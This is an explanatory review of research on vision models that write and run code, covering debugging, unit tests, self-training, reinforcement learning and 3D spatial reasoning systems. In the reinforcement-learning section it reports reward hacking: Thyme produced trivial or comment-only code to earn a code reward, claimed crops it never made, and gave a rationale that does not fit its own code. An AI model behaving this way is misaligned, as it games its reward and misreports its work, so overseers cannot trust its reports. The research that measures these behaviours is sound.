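The difficulty is that a good language model tends to fill the gap correctly. On TallyQA, the counting benchmark, only 3.7% of the changed programs gave a wrong answer when CodeLlama always chose the most likely next token. Wu and colleagues therefore use mask-best sampling, which rules out the most likely token and chooses among the rest. If pᵢ is the original probability of token i, and p* is that of the most likely token, the new probabilities are

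p′ᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − p*)

for every other token, and zero for the most likely one. Suppose a program needs a list index, and the model assigns 60% to `-1`, 30% to `0` and 10% to `1`. Mask-best sampling removes `-1` and raises the others to 75% and 25%. The result is likely to be a mistake that a language model might really make. The method leaves a token alone if it leads the second most likely by 0.9 or more, and changes only a limited number of tokens per gap, so the code usually remains sensible.

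With mask-best sampling, 38.9% of the changed TallyQA programs gave wrong answers. The mistakes were also more varied than the earlier ones, many of which came from using a variable before creating it. In total, Wu and colleagues collected about 47,700 pairs.

The critic also trains on programs that CodeLlama got wrong by itself, in which the location of the error isn't marked. A vision model may have caused some of those wrong answers, so the critic probably learns to recognize suspicious results as well as faulty code, which can help with repairs. For the question "Is this a bookcase or a bed?", a program returned "bookcase or bed" because the detector had wrongly reported a bed. After two rounds, VDebugger had worked around the detector's error by adding a call to `best_text_match`, which chose "bookcase".

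### Gains with training and losses without it

Wu and colleagues compared VDebugger with two methods that prompt CodeLlama to repair programs without any training for the job. SelfDebug rewrites the program after reading the same kind of trace as VDebugger. LDB goes through the program block by block. These are average scores over six benchmarks:

| Method | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
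| No debugging | 51.7% | 54.1% |
| SelfDebug | 51.4% | 45.6% |
| LDB | 48.7% | 48.3% |
| VDebugger | 53.6% | 55.5% |

VDebugger raised scores on every benchmark, by up to 3.2 points, while both untrained methods lowered the average. With the 13-billion-parameter model, SelfDebug reduced the RefCOCO score from 56.7% to 41.2%, so it must have broken many programs that had worked. SelfDebug also had access to the trace, so VDebugger's training must account for much of the difference between the two methods.

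VDebugger still gained 1.2 points on average without traces, compared with about 2 points with them. Traces raised the critic's accuracy at judging programs from 66.5% to 74.1%, but the refiner's success rate only from 30.7% to 31.8%. The share of faulty programs the refiner fixed ranged from about 10% on TallyQA to 57% on RefCOCO+. The low rate on TallyQA makes sense if the detector causes most counting errors, because better code can't always make up for an object the detector missed.

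VDebugger can also repair programs from stronger language models. It raised GPT-3.5's average score from 54.3% to 56.5%, with a gain of 4.9 points on NLVRv2. On GQA with the stronger vision model InstructBLIP, where ordinary programs had barely helped, VDebugger raised the score from 48.4% to 51.1%. Each question took 56% longer than with ViperGPT alone, mainly because the system had to run the programs again.

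These gains required labeled answers from the benchmarks' training sets, so this version of ViperGPT is no longer zero-shot. But some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data. On COVR, VDebugger raised CodeLlama-7B's score from 41.5% to 43.8%, and the larger model's from 46.9% to 47.9%.

### Testing programs on generated pictures

Programmers often check code with unit tests, which run it on inputs with known correct outputs. A test for a visual program needs an image and the correct answer to the program's question about that image. *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes ViUniT, a system that generates both automatically.

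ViUniT uses a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to write descriptions of possible pictures from the question, each with an expected answer. It normally selects five, first taking one for each expected answer and then adding the descriptions that differ most from those already selected. An image generator turns the selected descriptions into pictures. ViUniT runs each candidate program on all five pictures and gives it 1 for the expected answer, 0 for a different answer and −0.1 for a crash. The program's score is the average.

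The supplement to the conference version, *ViUniT* (2025), shows three candidate programs for the question "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?"

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | no | yes | no | yes | yes | |
| Search for "plastic table" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 5 |
| Search for "plastic" or "table" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 5 |
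| Find tables, then check for plastic | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 5 of 5 |

ViUniT selects the last program, which answers "no" for the real photograph. This program is still flawed because it loops over the tables but checks the whole picture for plastic each time, instead of the individual table. It could therefore wrongly answer "yes" if a wooden table stood next to a plastic chair, and the five tests did not expose this.

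The language model does better if it writes the tests without seeing the candidate program, especially when there are many tests and candidates. Programmers likewise try to keep tests independent of the code. Most of the benefit came from the first five tests.

### How much the tests helped

Panagopoulou and colleagues report an average gain of 11.4 points when tests choose among five programs, compared with writing one program. This figure counts every crash as a wrong answer. The supplement to *ViUniT* also gives scores with a fallback like ViperGPT's, in which BLIP-2 answers the GQA question after a crash:

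| Method on GQA | Crash counts as wrong | BLIP-2 answers after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, one program | 36.0% | 44.8% |
| Most common answer of five programs | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| Tests choose among five programs | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| CodeGemma-7B, one program | 41.8% | 44.8% |
| Most common answer of five programs | 43.9% | 46.6% |
| Tests choose among five programs | 48.0% | 48.1% |

With BLIP-2 as a fallback, the tests added 4.5 points for CodeLlama and 3.3 for CodeGemma over a single program. They added only 0.2 and 1.5 points over a simple vote among five programs. Much of the original gain therefore came from choosing programs that don't crash.

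In the other two benchmarks, Winoground and SugarCREPE, the task is to judge whether a sentence matches a picture. Half the pairs in Winoground match, so answering "yes" every time would score 50%. ViUniT scored 49.7% and 51.9% on it, so averages that include Winoground are weak evidence of how well the chosen programs reason.

Tests can also be used to reject programs. If no candidate scores at least 0.7, which means passing four of five tests, an end-to-end model, BLIP-2, answers instead. On GQA, this raised the score to about 54% for both language models, from about 45% when BLIP-2 answered only after a program crashed. But the comparison has no baseline in which BLIP-2 answers every question, so some of the gain may come from using it more often.

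The tests themselves are often wrong. When people checked 300 of them, the expected answer fit the picture in 75% of cases overall and in 68% for GQA. The most common problem was that the image generator had left out an object. If each GQA test is valid with a probability of 68%, independently of the others, even a perfect program with perfect vision models would pass at least four of five tests only about 49% of the time:

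0.68⁵ + 5 × 0.68⁴ × 0.32 ≈ 0.49

Invalid tests do less harm when ViUniT only compares programs, because all the candidates face the same ones.

### Right answers from wrong programs

Accuracy alone can't show whether a program would work on another picture. Panagopoulou and colleagues examined 100 CodeLlama-7B programs that had answered GQA questions correctly, and report that 33% of the programs were wrong. About 23% of the total needed significant rewriting. (One sentence in their introduction gives 33% as the share of programs that were correct, but this contradicts the other figures in the same sentence.)

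Wu and colleagues made a similar check of their training data and judged only 16% of the GQA programs to be wrong, although the same language model had written the programs in both studies. The two groups may have applied different standards. For NLVRv2, the share was 40%, as might be expected, because a wrong program can easily get a yes-or-no answer right by chance. VDebugger was therefore trained on many wrong programs that were labelled correct.

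In another evaluation, two experienced Python programmers graded 100 programs with correct answers from each setup. They rated 77% as fully correct without tests and 86% when tests had chosen the program. With 100 programs in each group, this difference could still be due to chance. The most common fault also changed, from incorrect logic without tests to a missing check with them, as when a program takes the first item of a list that might be empty. Such a program usually passes the tests because the generated pictures tend to contain the object it needs.

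### Which signals helped

Error messages helped least, and made no difference in the experiments by Stanic and colleagues. When Panagopoulou and colleagues gave language models an error message and let them try again, GQA scores rose from 36.0% to 37.9% for CodeLlama and from 41.8% to 42.6% for CodeGemma. Giving the models unit test results instead raised the scores to 46.7% and 45.8%. Test results can reveal faulty logic in a program that runs, while a program produces an error message only when it crashes. But crashes were counted as wrong answers, so these scores probably overstate the advantage in a system with a fallback.

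Traces helped a model locate mistakes only if it had trained on examples of debugging. Labels made that training possible, and 16 of them were enough to improve the examples in a prompt. But labels also reward programs that get the right answer by luck.

Panagopoulou and colleagues compared labels and tests by using each as the reward for further training. Models trained with tests scored an average of 1.3 points higher, but repeated runs with the label reward varied by up to 12 points on one benchmark measure, so this is not firm evidence that tests are better. It does suggest that generated tests can replace labels when none are available. The language models in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most were small. Stronger models may do more with an error message alone.

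## Training models on the programs they write

VDebugger trained separate models to repair programs. Another option is to train the program generator itself to write better programs, but no large collection of correct visual programs exists to train it on. People who write such programs need to know Python and the weaknesses of each tool. A detector may find a "white mug" easily but struggle with a "microwaveable mug". Questions with known answers are much easier to find, and GQA alone has millions of them. Researchers have therefore had models write their own programs and used the known answers to choose which of those programs to train on.

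### Keeping the programs that answer correctly

*Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*, by Khan and colleagues (2024), describes a method called VisReP. It trains CodeLlama-7B to write programs for ViperGPT's tools. On GQA, it works like this:

1. Khan and colleagues take about 10,000 training questions, 100 for each of roughly 100 question types.
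2. CodeLlama writes a program for each question, and Python runs it on the picture.
3. VisReP keeps the programs whose answers match the labels and discards the rest.
4. Fine-tuning adjusts CodeLlama's weights to make the remaining programs more likely.
5. The improved model writes new programs for the same questions, and the cycle repeats.

If y is the correct answer, the reward for a program z is

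R(x, z, y) = 1 if φ(x, z) = y, and 0 otherwise

Training minimizes the average of

R(x, z, y) × (−log π(z | q))

where π(z | q) is the probability that the model assigns to the program. A wrong answer makes the whole term zero, so discarding those programs has the same effect as computing the reward.

This is a simple form of REINFORCE, which Johnson and colleagues found hard to use from scratch. VisReP has an easier start because its vision models already work and its language model already writes programs that answer half the GQA questions correctly.

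| Task | CodeLlama-7B before | CodeLlama-7B after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 50.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| Omnilabel, finding described objects (F1) | 37.3% | 42.4% | 40.0% |
| Omnilabel, descriptions on which the detector alone found nothing (F1) | 23.7% | 28.1% | 26.0% |
| SugarCREPE, matching sentences to pictures | 43.5% | 58.7% | 48.9% |
| Winoground, the same task | 41.3% | 52.7% | 45.6% |

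After training, the small model beat the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo on every task. The gains in matching sentences to pictures are the least impressive, though they look the largest. Guessing would score about 50% on the balanced SugarCREPE set, and both untrained models scored below that. Part of the gain probably came from more programs returning a usable answer.

Some of what the model learned carried over to other tasks. After training on GQA alone, its score rose from 46.6% to 61.0% on VQAv2 and from 12.6% to 33.7% on OK-VQA. The programs could not look up outside knowledge in these tests, so better lookup can't explain the OK-VQA gain. The model may have become better at choosing when to use the question-answering model.

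Several of the printed programs support that explanation. The untrained model had used the object detector to search for "meat in a box" and "donuts on a plate", phrases too complicated for the detector, but the trained model no longer did so. The trained model also wrote the program that passed the question about cloudy weather straight to `simple_query`. The number of different code structures fell by almost half during training, so the programs became more uniform.

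### Rewarding a wrong program

The reward depends only on the answer, so a program with faulty logic can earn it. One program that the supplement lists as a success is meant to determine whether a carpet and a frame are made of the same material. It compares the materials only if the frame has the property "carpet", and otherwise returns "no". Hardly any frame would have that property, so the program would answer "no" for almost any photograph, and "no" happened to be the correct answer for this one.

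Such luck is common with yes-or-no questions. If half the correct answers are "yes" and a program answers at random, it earns the reward half the time:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

Khan and colleagues put this at about 25%, but their figure counts only one of the two ways to match. The trained model got worse almost only on question types with yes-or-no answers or a few options to choose from.

Repeating the cycle made this worse, because each round trained the model on its earlier lucky mistakes, and accuracy eventually fell. Khan and colleagues stabilized training by correcting one faulty program by hand for each question type on which accuracy was falling. They put the corrected program in the prompt as an example whenever the model wrote programs for that type. With these corrections, the model improved on most question types over ten rounds.

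The method doesn't need many labels. Ten labeled questions per type, or about 1,000 in total, still gave a clear gain. One question per type gave almost no gain unless the model could write ten programs for each question.

### Turning programs into written reasoning

VisReP still has to run a program for every new question. *Visual Program Distillation* (Hu, Stretcu and colleagues, 2023) uses programs only to create training data for a single vision-language model, which then answers questions by itself.

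For each training question, Google's language model PaLM-2 writes five programs in the style of ViperGPT. The system runs all five and records every tool call with its inputs and outputs. It drops programs that crash or give the wrong answer, and if several remain, it picks the one PaLM-2 scored highest. PaLM-2 then rewrites the record of that run as ordinary sentences, following 20 hand-written examples. For a question about the number of yellow buses, the sentences would give the location of the buses, which of them are yellow, and how many yellow buses there are.

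The vision-language model trains on two tasks at once, with the loss

L = L_label + L_rationale

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the short answer, and the second how badly it predicts the written reasoning. If no program gave the right answer, the question still contributes to the first term.

Writing five programs instead of one raised the success rate of finding a program with the right answer by 45% on GQA and A-OKVQA, 33% on OK-VQA and 10% on TallyQA. But more attempts also make a lucky match more likely. If five faulty programs guess independently on a yes-or-no question, the chance that at least one matches the label is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The filter is therefore much stricter for open questions than for yes-or-no questions.

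Hu and colleagues trained two Google models this way, PaLI-3 (5 billion parameters) and PaLI-X (55 billion). They compared each with a version trained on the same images, questions and answers, but without the reasoning from programs.

| Benchmark | PaLI-3 without | PaLI-3 with | PaLI-X without | PaLI-X with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 59.7% | 61.3% | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| TallyQA, complex counting | 70.4% | 70.9% | 75.4% | 76.6% |
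| OK-VQA | 56.7% | 57.5% | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| A-OKVQA, free answers | 57.6% | 56.5% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| MMBench, a test of mixed abilities | 68.6% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 76.2% |

Each model improved on nine of the ten scores that Hu and colleagues report, but only by an average of 0.5 points for PaLI-3 and 0.7 for PaLI-X. The gain was larger on a dataset of hateful memes, where accuracy rose from 77.6% with labels alone to 80.8% with the reasoning.

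After this training, PaLI-X was much more accurate than programs of the kind it had learned from. Hu and colleagues suggest that filtering the programs by their answers had made them better training data. However, PaLI-X was nearly as accurate when trained without the programs, so most of its advantage over them probably came from its own abilities and from the labels.

The reasoning improved more clearly. Three people rated the outputs for 600 questions and found that when the model gave an explanation, every step was true 87.2% of the time. This was 14.6 points higher than for PaLI-X trained without the reasoning data.

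### What is lost when the program no longer runs

A single model is faster and cheaper to run than a program that loads several models, but it lacks three advantages of running code.

The first is exact computation. A distilled model has to predict the results of counts and sums instead of running code to get them. Codex did this badly when it had to predict the output of its own PAL programs.

Inspection also becomes less reliable. Hu and colleagues' model produces its short answer and its reasoning in response to different instructions, so the reasoning may not be what led to the answer, whereas the intermediate values in a ViperGPT program are. The ratings show that the explanations are usually true, but they don't measure whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answers.

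Finally, nobody can replace individual tools in a distilled model. To benefit from a better object detector, the model needs new training data and another round of training.

### Reinforcement learning for code that works on images

In 2025, several groups began training vision-language models to write and run code while answering. Unlike ViperGPT's program generator, these models receive the picture before writing any code and the result of each piece of code before continuing. The code usually crops, enlarges or rotates the picture, or does a calculation, rather than calling expert models, and the model then interprets the result itself.

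The model usually learns first by imitating worked examples that contain code, and then by reinforcement learning. Most of these systems use a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each question several times and training raises the probability of the attempts whose reward is above the group's average.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Thyme*, started with about 500,000 worked examples. For the second stage, they combined public data with 10,000 high-resolution images for which annotators had written questions about small details, covering at most 5% of the picture. The reward is

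r = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Here, "result" is 1 for a correct answer, "consistency" measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and "format" measures whether the output has the required structure. No term rewards the use of code. A correct, consistent and well-formed response earns 2, and a wrong but well-formed one earns 0.5.

Thyme improved on its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mainly in tests that require finding small details. Its score rose from 76.4% to 82.2% on V*, a visual search benchmark, and from 68.8% to 77.0% on HRBench-4K, which uses very large images. Gains in mathematics were mostly smaller. For example, its MathVista score rose from 68.2% to 70.0%.

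Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, address a problem that others had also reported, which is that models tend to stop using tools during reinforcement learning. They pay the model for each call:

R = R_acc + 0.1 × n, if the answer is correct

R_acc is 1 for a correct answer, and n is the number of tool calls. A wrong answer gets no reward. Without the bonus, the model quickly dropped to making few tool calls. It did slightly better early in training but fell behind after about 500 steps.

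The bonus can also penalize a good answer. Suppose the model answers a question correctly eight times, using four calls in seven attempts and none in the eighth. The seven attempts earn 1.4 each and the eighth earns 1.0, which is 0.35 below the group's average of 1.35. Training then makes the direct answer less likely, although it was correct and needed no calls. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by training on the groups whose rewards vary most, which usually contain both right and wrong answers.

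They trained their image model, PyVision-Image, on 7,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and 44,000 visual search questions. The next table gives their comparison of systems built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including Mini-o3, which can crop pictures but doesn't write code.

| System | Tools | V* | HRBench-4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 78.5% | 71.6% |
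| DeepEyes | Cropping | 85.6% | 75.1% |
| Mini-o3 | Cropping | 88.2% | 77.5% |
| Thyme | Python | 82.2% | 77.0% |
| CodeV | Python | 84.8% | 76.1% |
| PyVision-Image | Python | 88.7% | 78.1% |

PyVision-Image scored highest, but only 0.5 points above Mini-o3 on V*, which has 191 questions. For this kind of task, writing free-form code seems to offer little advantage over using a cropping tool. PyVision-Image also gained 13.1 points on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark, but only 3.8 on TIR-Bench, whose tasks are meant to require several rounds of tool use.

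Code had a clearer benefit for videos, where PyVision-Video's main advantage was using fewer visual tokens. It loads the video only into Python and writes code to select which frames to view. It scored 44.0% on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, using about 5,000 visual tokens per question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.0% using about 45,000. SpaceR, the model whose training data PyVision-Video used for reinforcement learning, scored slightly higher, at 45.6%, but used about 25,000.

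### Code that the model doesn't need

Comparing a trained model with its starting point doesn't show how much the code helped, because reinforcement learning can also improve the model's ability to answer directly. For example, Hou and colleagues found that Thyme ran a visual tool in fewer than 10% of its attempts at visual search questions. It often wrote about a "cropped image" without having cropped anything.

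Rewarding a model for writing code doesn't necessarily make the code useful. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded Thyme for code that ran without errors, it began to write code for trivial additions, crop pictures that were already simple, and even produce code blocks containing only comments. Its average score was 64.5%, compared with 65.7% when it was rewarded for consistency instead.

The text around the code can be misleading too. In one published example, Thyme rotates a slanted formula by 172 degrees and then reads it correctly. According to a comment in the code, the angle comes from the filename, but the filename, `OCR_55251.png`, contains no angle. Thyme may be imitating its training examples, for which Zhang and colleagues supplied the true angles because most models couldn't work them out.

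CodeV, Hou and colleagues' system, rewards each tool result instead of each call. A second model receives the question and the result, but not the code or the reasoning, and judges whether the result contains useful evidence. CodeV's tool use was faithful about 1.3 to 2 times as often as that of other systems that regularly used tools. Part of this advantage is expected because the test used nearly the same criterion as the reward.

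Their comparison of training methods, all starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, helps to separate the effect of code from that of training:

| Training | Reasoning tasks | Perception tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 62.8% |
| Worked examples only | 47.7% | 61.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.9% | 67.0% |
| Both, rewarding only correct answers | 51.2% | 67.5% |
| Both, also rewarding useful tool results (CodeV) | 54.2% | 69.7% |

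The model trained only with reinforcement learning soon stopped using code almost entirely. It still achieved 71% of CodeV's gain on reasoning tasks and 61% of the gain on perception tasks.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measured this more directly for a cropping tool. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B by rewarding only correct answers, and tested them throughout training with and without the tool. The gain in accuracy with the tool equals the gain without it plus the change in the gap between the two accuracies. They added up the absolute sizes of these two parts over training, and the change in the gap made up only 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. For Qwen3-VL, the gap narrowed because accuracy without the tool rose faster. Training Qwen2.5-VL without the tool led to almost the same tool-free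 accuracy as training with it (64.4% compared with 63.6%).

The tool could still help. Before this training, Qwen3-VL, whose developers had already taught it to crop, scored 61.2% with the tool and 53.0% without. Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of questions that a model got right without the tool but wrong with it. It did little for the hardest questions. Among those that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong, Ma and colleagues examined 100 cases in which it hadn't used the tool and judged that it should have in 82. In 99 cases in which it had used the tool, it cropped the wrong region 52 times and misread a good crop 37 times.

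Ma and colleagues also found that a bonus for tool calls mostly changed how often the model used the tool. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who saw a benefit, but that benefit appeared only after 500 steps, and Ma and colleagues trained for 200.

Choosing training questions that need the tool may work better than rewarding every tool call. *V-Thinker* (2025) includes 3,000 examples that the starting model got wrong with the original image but right with an edited version. Most benchmarks contain few such questions. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which leading visual agents had solved problems with tools and could still solve 93% to 96% of them without tools. The paper's own benchmark tests quantities that nobody can judge by eye, such as how many pixels part of a picture has shifted. GPT-5.6-luna scored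 below 30% on it without code and 43.0% with code. Instructions that the model wrote after analyzing its failed programs raised the score to 66.6% without any change to its weights.

Some recent training methods need no answer labels. *CodingDINO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite pictures and videos as programs that redraw them, and rewards it for how closely the drawing matches the original. The model can look at its drawing and revise the code, but training also improves its first draft, so it needs to revise less.

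## Programs for 3D questions, from one pass to many steps

Questions about real distances, sizes and viewpoints suit generated code better than most questions about photographs do, because answering them takes measurement and geometry as well as recognition. Several systems since 2025 have specialized in them. The earlier ones write the whole program in one pass, as ViperGPT does, while a system from June 2026 writes code in steps and looks at the results of each step before writing the next.

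### From pixels to meters

*Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called VADAR and Omni3D-Bench, a set of about 500 questions about photographs of real scenes. One question is how tall the table would be if the frontmost chair were 6 meters tall. Real chairs are much shorter, so knowing the usual size of furniture doesn't help.

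The answer follows from the way cameras work. If an object is h pixels tall in the picture and d meters from the camera, its real height is

H = h × d / f

where f is the camera's focal length, measured in pixels. The focal length cancels out when a program compares two objects in the same picture. Suppose the chair's box is 300 pixels tall and the chair is 2 meters away, while the table's box is 150 pixels tall and the table is 3 meters away. Then

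table height = 6 × (150 × 3) / (300 × 2) = 4.5 meters

Comparing the boxes alone would give 3 meters. The calculation takes one line of Python, but its accuracy depends on the measurements. If the depth model puts the table 3.5 meters away instead of 3, the answer becomes 5.25 meters.

A program can also answer viewpoint questions with a small calculation. Suppose a sofa faces east, and a table stands 2 meters east and 1 meter south of it. For someone sitting on the sofa, forward is east and right is south, so the table is 2 meters ahead and 1 meter to the right. A program gets these numbers by taking the dot product of the table's relative position, (2, −1), with the forward direction, (1, 0), and with the rightward direction, (0, −1). *Geometrically Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reports that without such a calculation, a vision-language model tends to infer correctly that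 someone on the sofa faces the same way as the sofa, but then lose the geometric detail because it has to represent the table's position in words.

### VADAR writes its own functions

ViperGPT's specification has a function for depth but none for real size, so every program about sizes has to work out the geometry again. VADAR has a language model, GPT-4o, write such functions before it writes any programs. It starts with tools that find objects, measure their boxes, estimate depth, answer questions about an object and check whether two boxes show the same object. It then works in four steps:

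1. GPT-4o reads 15 questions, without their answers, and proposes functions that might help with questions of that kind. At this point it writes only their names, inputs, outputs and purposes.
2. GPT-4o writes the code for each function. It can use the basic tools and the other proposed functions.
3. Python runs each function on placeholder inputs. If there is an error, GPT-4o revises the code, up to five times.
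4. For each question, GPT-4o reads the extended API specification, writes a plan and then writes a program. If the program crashes, GPT-4o writes a new one, again up to five times.

The functions can call each other. For example, `count_objects_left_of` may call `is_left_of` before `is_left_of` exists. When the test run reveals the missing function, the system has GPT-4o write it first. But the test only catches crashes, so an `is_left_of` that swapped left and right would pass.

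Marsili and colleagues tested VADAR on Omni3D-Bench and on 1,155 questions from CLEVR, the dataset of geometric objects that the neural module networks used. They also estimated how well each system would do if its vision tools made no mistakes. For CLEVR they took the correct tool results from the dataset, and for 50 questions from Omni3D-Bench they judged the programs by hand.

| System | CLEVR | CLEVR, perfect vision | Omni3D-Bench | 50 Omni3D-Bench questions, perfect vision |
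|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg | 31.2% | 39.9% | 13.5% | 66.0% |
| ViperGPT | 26.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% | 54.9% |
| VADAR | 53.6% | 83.0% | 40.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o, no program | 58.4% | – | 42.9% | – |

VADAR did much better than ViperGPT and VisProg. With perfect vision, its programs would have answered 83.0% of the CLEVR questions correctly, so most of its errors there came from the vision tools. ViperGPT's programs often left out part of a question, and both older systems tended to treat "behind" as "above". VisProg was designed to look for things behind an object by cropping the area above it.

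However, GPT-4o scored higher on both benchmarks when it answered directly than when it wrote VADAR's programs. On GQA, where few questions involve 3D geometry, the gap was wider (54.9% to 46.1%), and VADAR did no better than VisProg.

The new functions also explain only a small part of VADAR's lead over ViperGPT. On 100 CLEVR questions, a version of VADAR that wrote programs without first writing functions scored 60.7%. Adding the functions raised this to 64.0%, and adding examples and advice to the prompts raised it to 66.7%. The supplement to *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* reports that VADAR's CLEVR score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs, so the functions' gain of 3.3 points on 100 questions could be chance. Better vision tools and a better language model probably mattered more. Marsili and colleagues ran ViperGPT with GPT-3.5 because ViperGPT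 scored higher with it than with GPT-4o.

Marsili and colleagues report on their project page that VADAR fails most often because of missed detections and wrong answers from the question-answering tool, especially when one object hides another. VADAR also struggles with questions that take five or more steps, such as whether there is a brown object in front of the yellow cylinder to the right of the cube behind the purple block.

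### Functions made from solved questions

VADAR creates its functions before it has answered any questions that could show which ones are useful. *Transductive Visual Programming* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the functions often weren't useful, since 94.2% of VADAR's programs still relied on the basic tools. The paper's own system, TVP, starts with nearly the same tools but creates a function only after it has solved several similar questions without one.

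For each question, TVP looks up similar questions it has already solved and puts their programs in the prompt as examples. GPT-4o writes several candidate programs, and Python runs them. GPT-4o then grades each program using the picture, the code and the intermediate results. If the best program gets a high enough grade, TVP saves it.

TVP regularly groups the saved programs by the similarity of their questions. If the programs in a group keep repeating the same calculation, such as the ratio of two objects' real sizes, GPT-4o turns it into a function like `compute_3d_ratio`. To test the function, TVP rewrites all the programs in the group to use it. Every rewritten program has to run, and where an answer changes, GPT-4o judges whether the new one is at least as good. TVP also merges functions that do nearly the same thing.

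This is a stricter test than VADAR's, since it uses real questions and pictures instead of placeholders. But "solved" only means that GPT-4o approved the program. TVP uses no answer labels, so a mistake that GPT-4o misses can end up in a function and, through it, in many later programs.

TVP scored 33.3% on Omni3D-Bench after going through the questions three times. VADAR scored 29.9% and GPT-4o 27.2%. These scores are lower than those Marsili and colleagues reported because numerical answers had to be within 10% of the true value to count as correct. The earlier scores used mean relative accuracy, which checks an answer against ten error limits from 50% down to 5% and gives the share it meets. An answer of 5.25 meters for a 4.5-meter table is off by about 17%, so it meets seven of the ten limits and scores 0.7, but it counts as wrong under the 10% rule.

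New functions accounted for about half of TVP's 3.4-point lead over VADAR. When Wu and colleagues let TVP save and reuse examples but not create functions, it scored 31.7%, which is 1.6 points, or about eight questions, below the full system. TVP used its new functions more than VADAR used its own, with 36.3% of TVP's programs calling only new functions, and the programs became shorter and simpler. The functions and examples from Omni3D-Bench also helped with questions from other spatial benchmarks, where TVP beat all the systems in the comparison.

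### Programs that move a camera

VADAR and TVP work with one photograph at a time. *pySpatial* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions about several photographs of the same place, such as what was behind the photographer when the third one was taken. The photographer's position and the answer may not appear together in any one photograph.

The system pySpatial first builds a 3D model of the scene. A reconstruction network estimates the depth of every pixel and the position and direction of the camera for every photograph. Each pixel then becomes a point in space:

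X = G⁻¹ π⁻¹(p, D(p), K⁻¹)

Here p is the pixel's position in the photograph and D(p) is its depth. K describes the camera's lens, and π⁻¹ uses it to compute where the point lies relative to the camera. G⁻¹ converts that into a position in the room. The points from all the photographs together form a rough 3D copy of the scene.

The language model writes a program that moves a virtual camera through this copy. For the question about the third view, the program could be roughly this:

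```python
recon = reconstruct(scene)
camera = turn_around(recon.extrinsics[2])
return synthesize_novel_view(recon, camera)
```

Other functions turn the camera left or right, by 45 degrees unless the program specifies another angle, and move it forward or backward. `describe_camera_motion` compares the camera positions of two photographs and returns one of eight directions in words. If the camera moved 1 meter forward and 1 meter to the right, the angle is 45 degrees and the function returns a diagonal direction.

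ViperGPT returns its program's result as the answer, while pySpatial gives the result to a vision-language model as evidence. The model uses this evidence, usually a new picture or a description, together with the original photographs to answer the question.

Luo and colleagues tested pySpatial on MindCube, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about rooms seen from a few viewpoints, where guessing scores about 32%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 58.6% with pySpatial and 45.6% alone. On a subset of 1,050 questions, pySpatial scored about 62%, compared with 42.3% for GPT-4o, 40.8% for VADAR and 37.0% for ViperGPT. Giving VADAR the same 3D reconstruction lowered its score to 35.6%. pySpatial's gain was small on questions in which the camera only rotates. On those questions in the full benchmark, it scored 43.2%, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 48.4% without tools.

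Few of pySpatial's errors came from its programs. In a sample of about 100 questions, it got 39% wrong. Faulty programs accounted for 6 percentage points of this, poor reconstructions for 13, and mistakes by the vision-language model for 20. The model made those mistakes in the final step, when it interpreted the program's result.

Luo and colleagues also used pySpatial to plan a route for a four-legged robot through two rooms to a toy mushroom. The robot reached the toy, while a plan by GPT-4.1 alone began with a wrong turn. This was a single demonstration, and people converted the planned movements into robot speeds by hand.

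### SpatialClaw works in steps

A single-pass program can't react to a bad intermediate result, such as a detector marking the wrong chair. *SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, June 2026) instead gives a vision-language model a persistent interpreter. The model writes one piece of code, called a cell, and receives its output before writing the next. SpatialClaw applies the approach of CodeAct, a general-purpose agent from 2024 that writes and runs Python, to questions about space. It needs no training, unlike models such as Thyme and PyVision-Image.

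The interpreter starts with the pictures or video frames already loaded. Its main tools are SAM3, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, and Depth Anything 3, which reconstructs the scene in 3D. There are also simple functions for geometry, drawing and plotting, and the usual scientific Python libraries. A question goes through these stages:

1. A planner, which is the same model in a separate session, reads the question and the tool descriptions but not the pictures. It writes a plan in words.
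2. The main model receives the question, the plan and up to 32 frames, and writes a cell.
3. A checker rejects code that would access files or the network. The interpreter runs the rest.
4. The model receives any printed text, a short description of each new variable, any error message, and any image that the code displayed with `show()`.
5. The model writes another cell or submits an answer. It has up to 30 steps.

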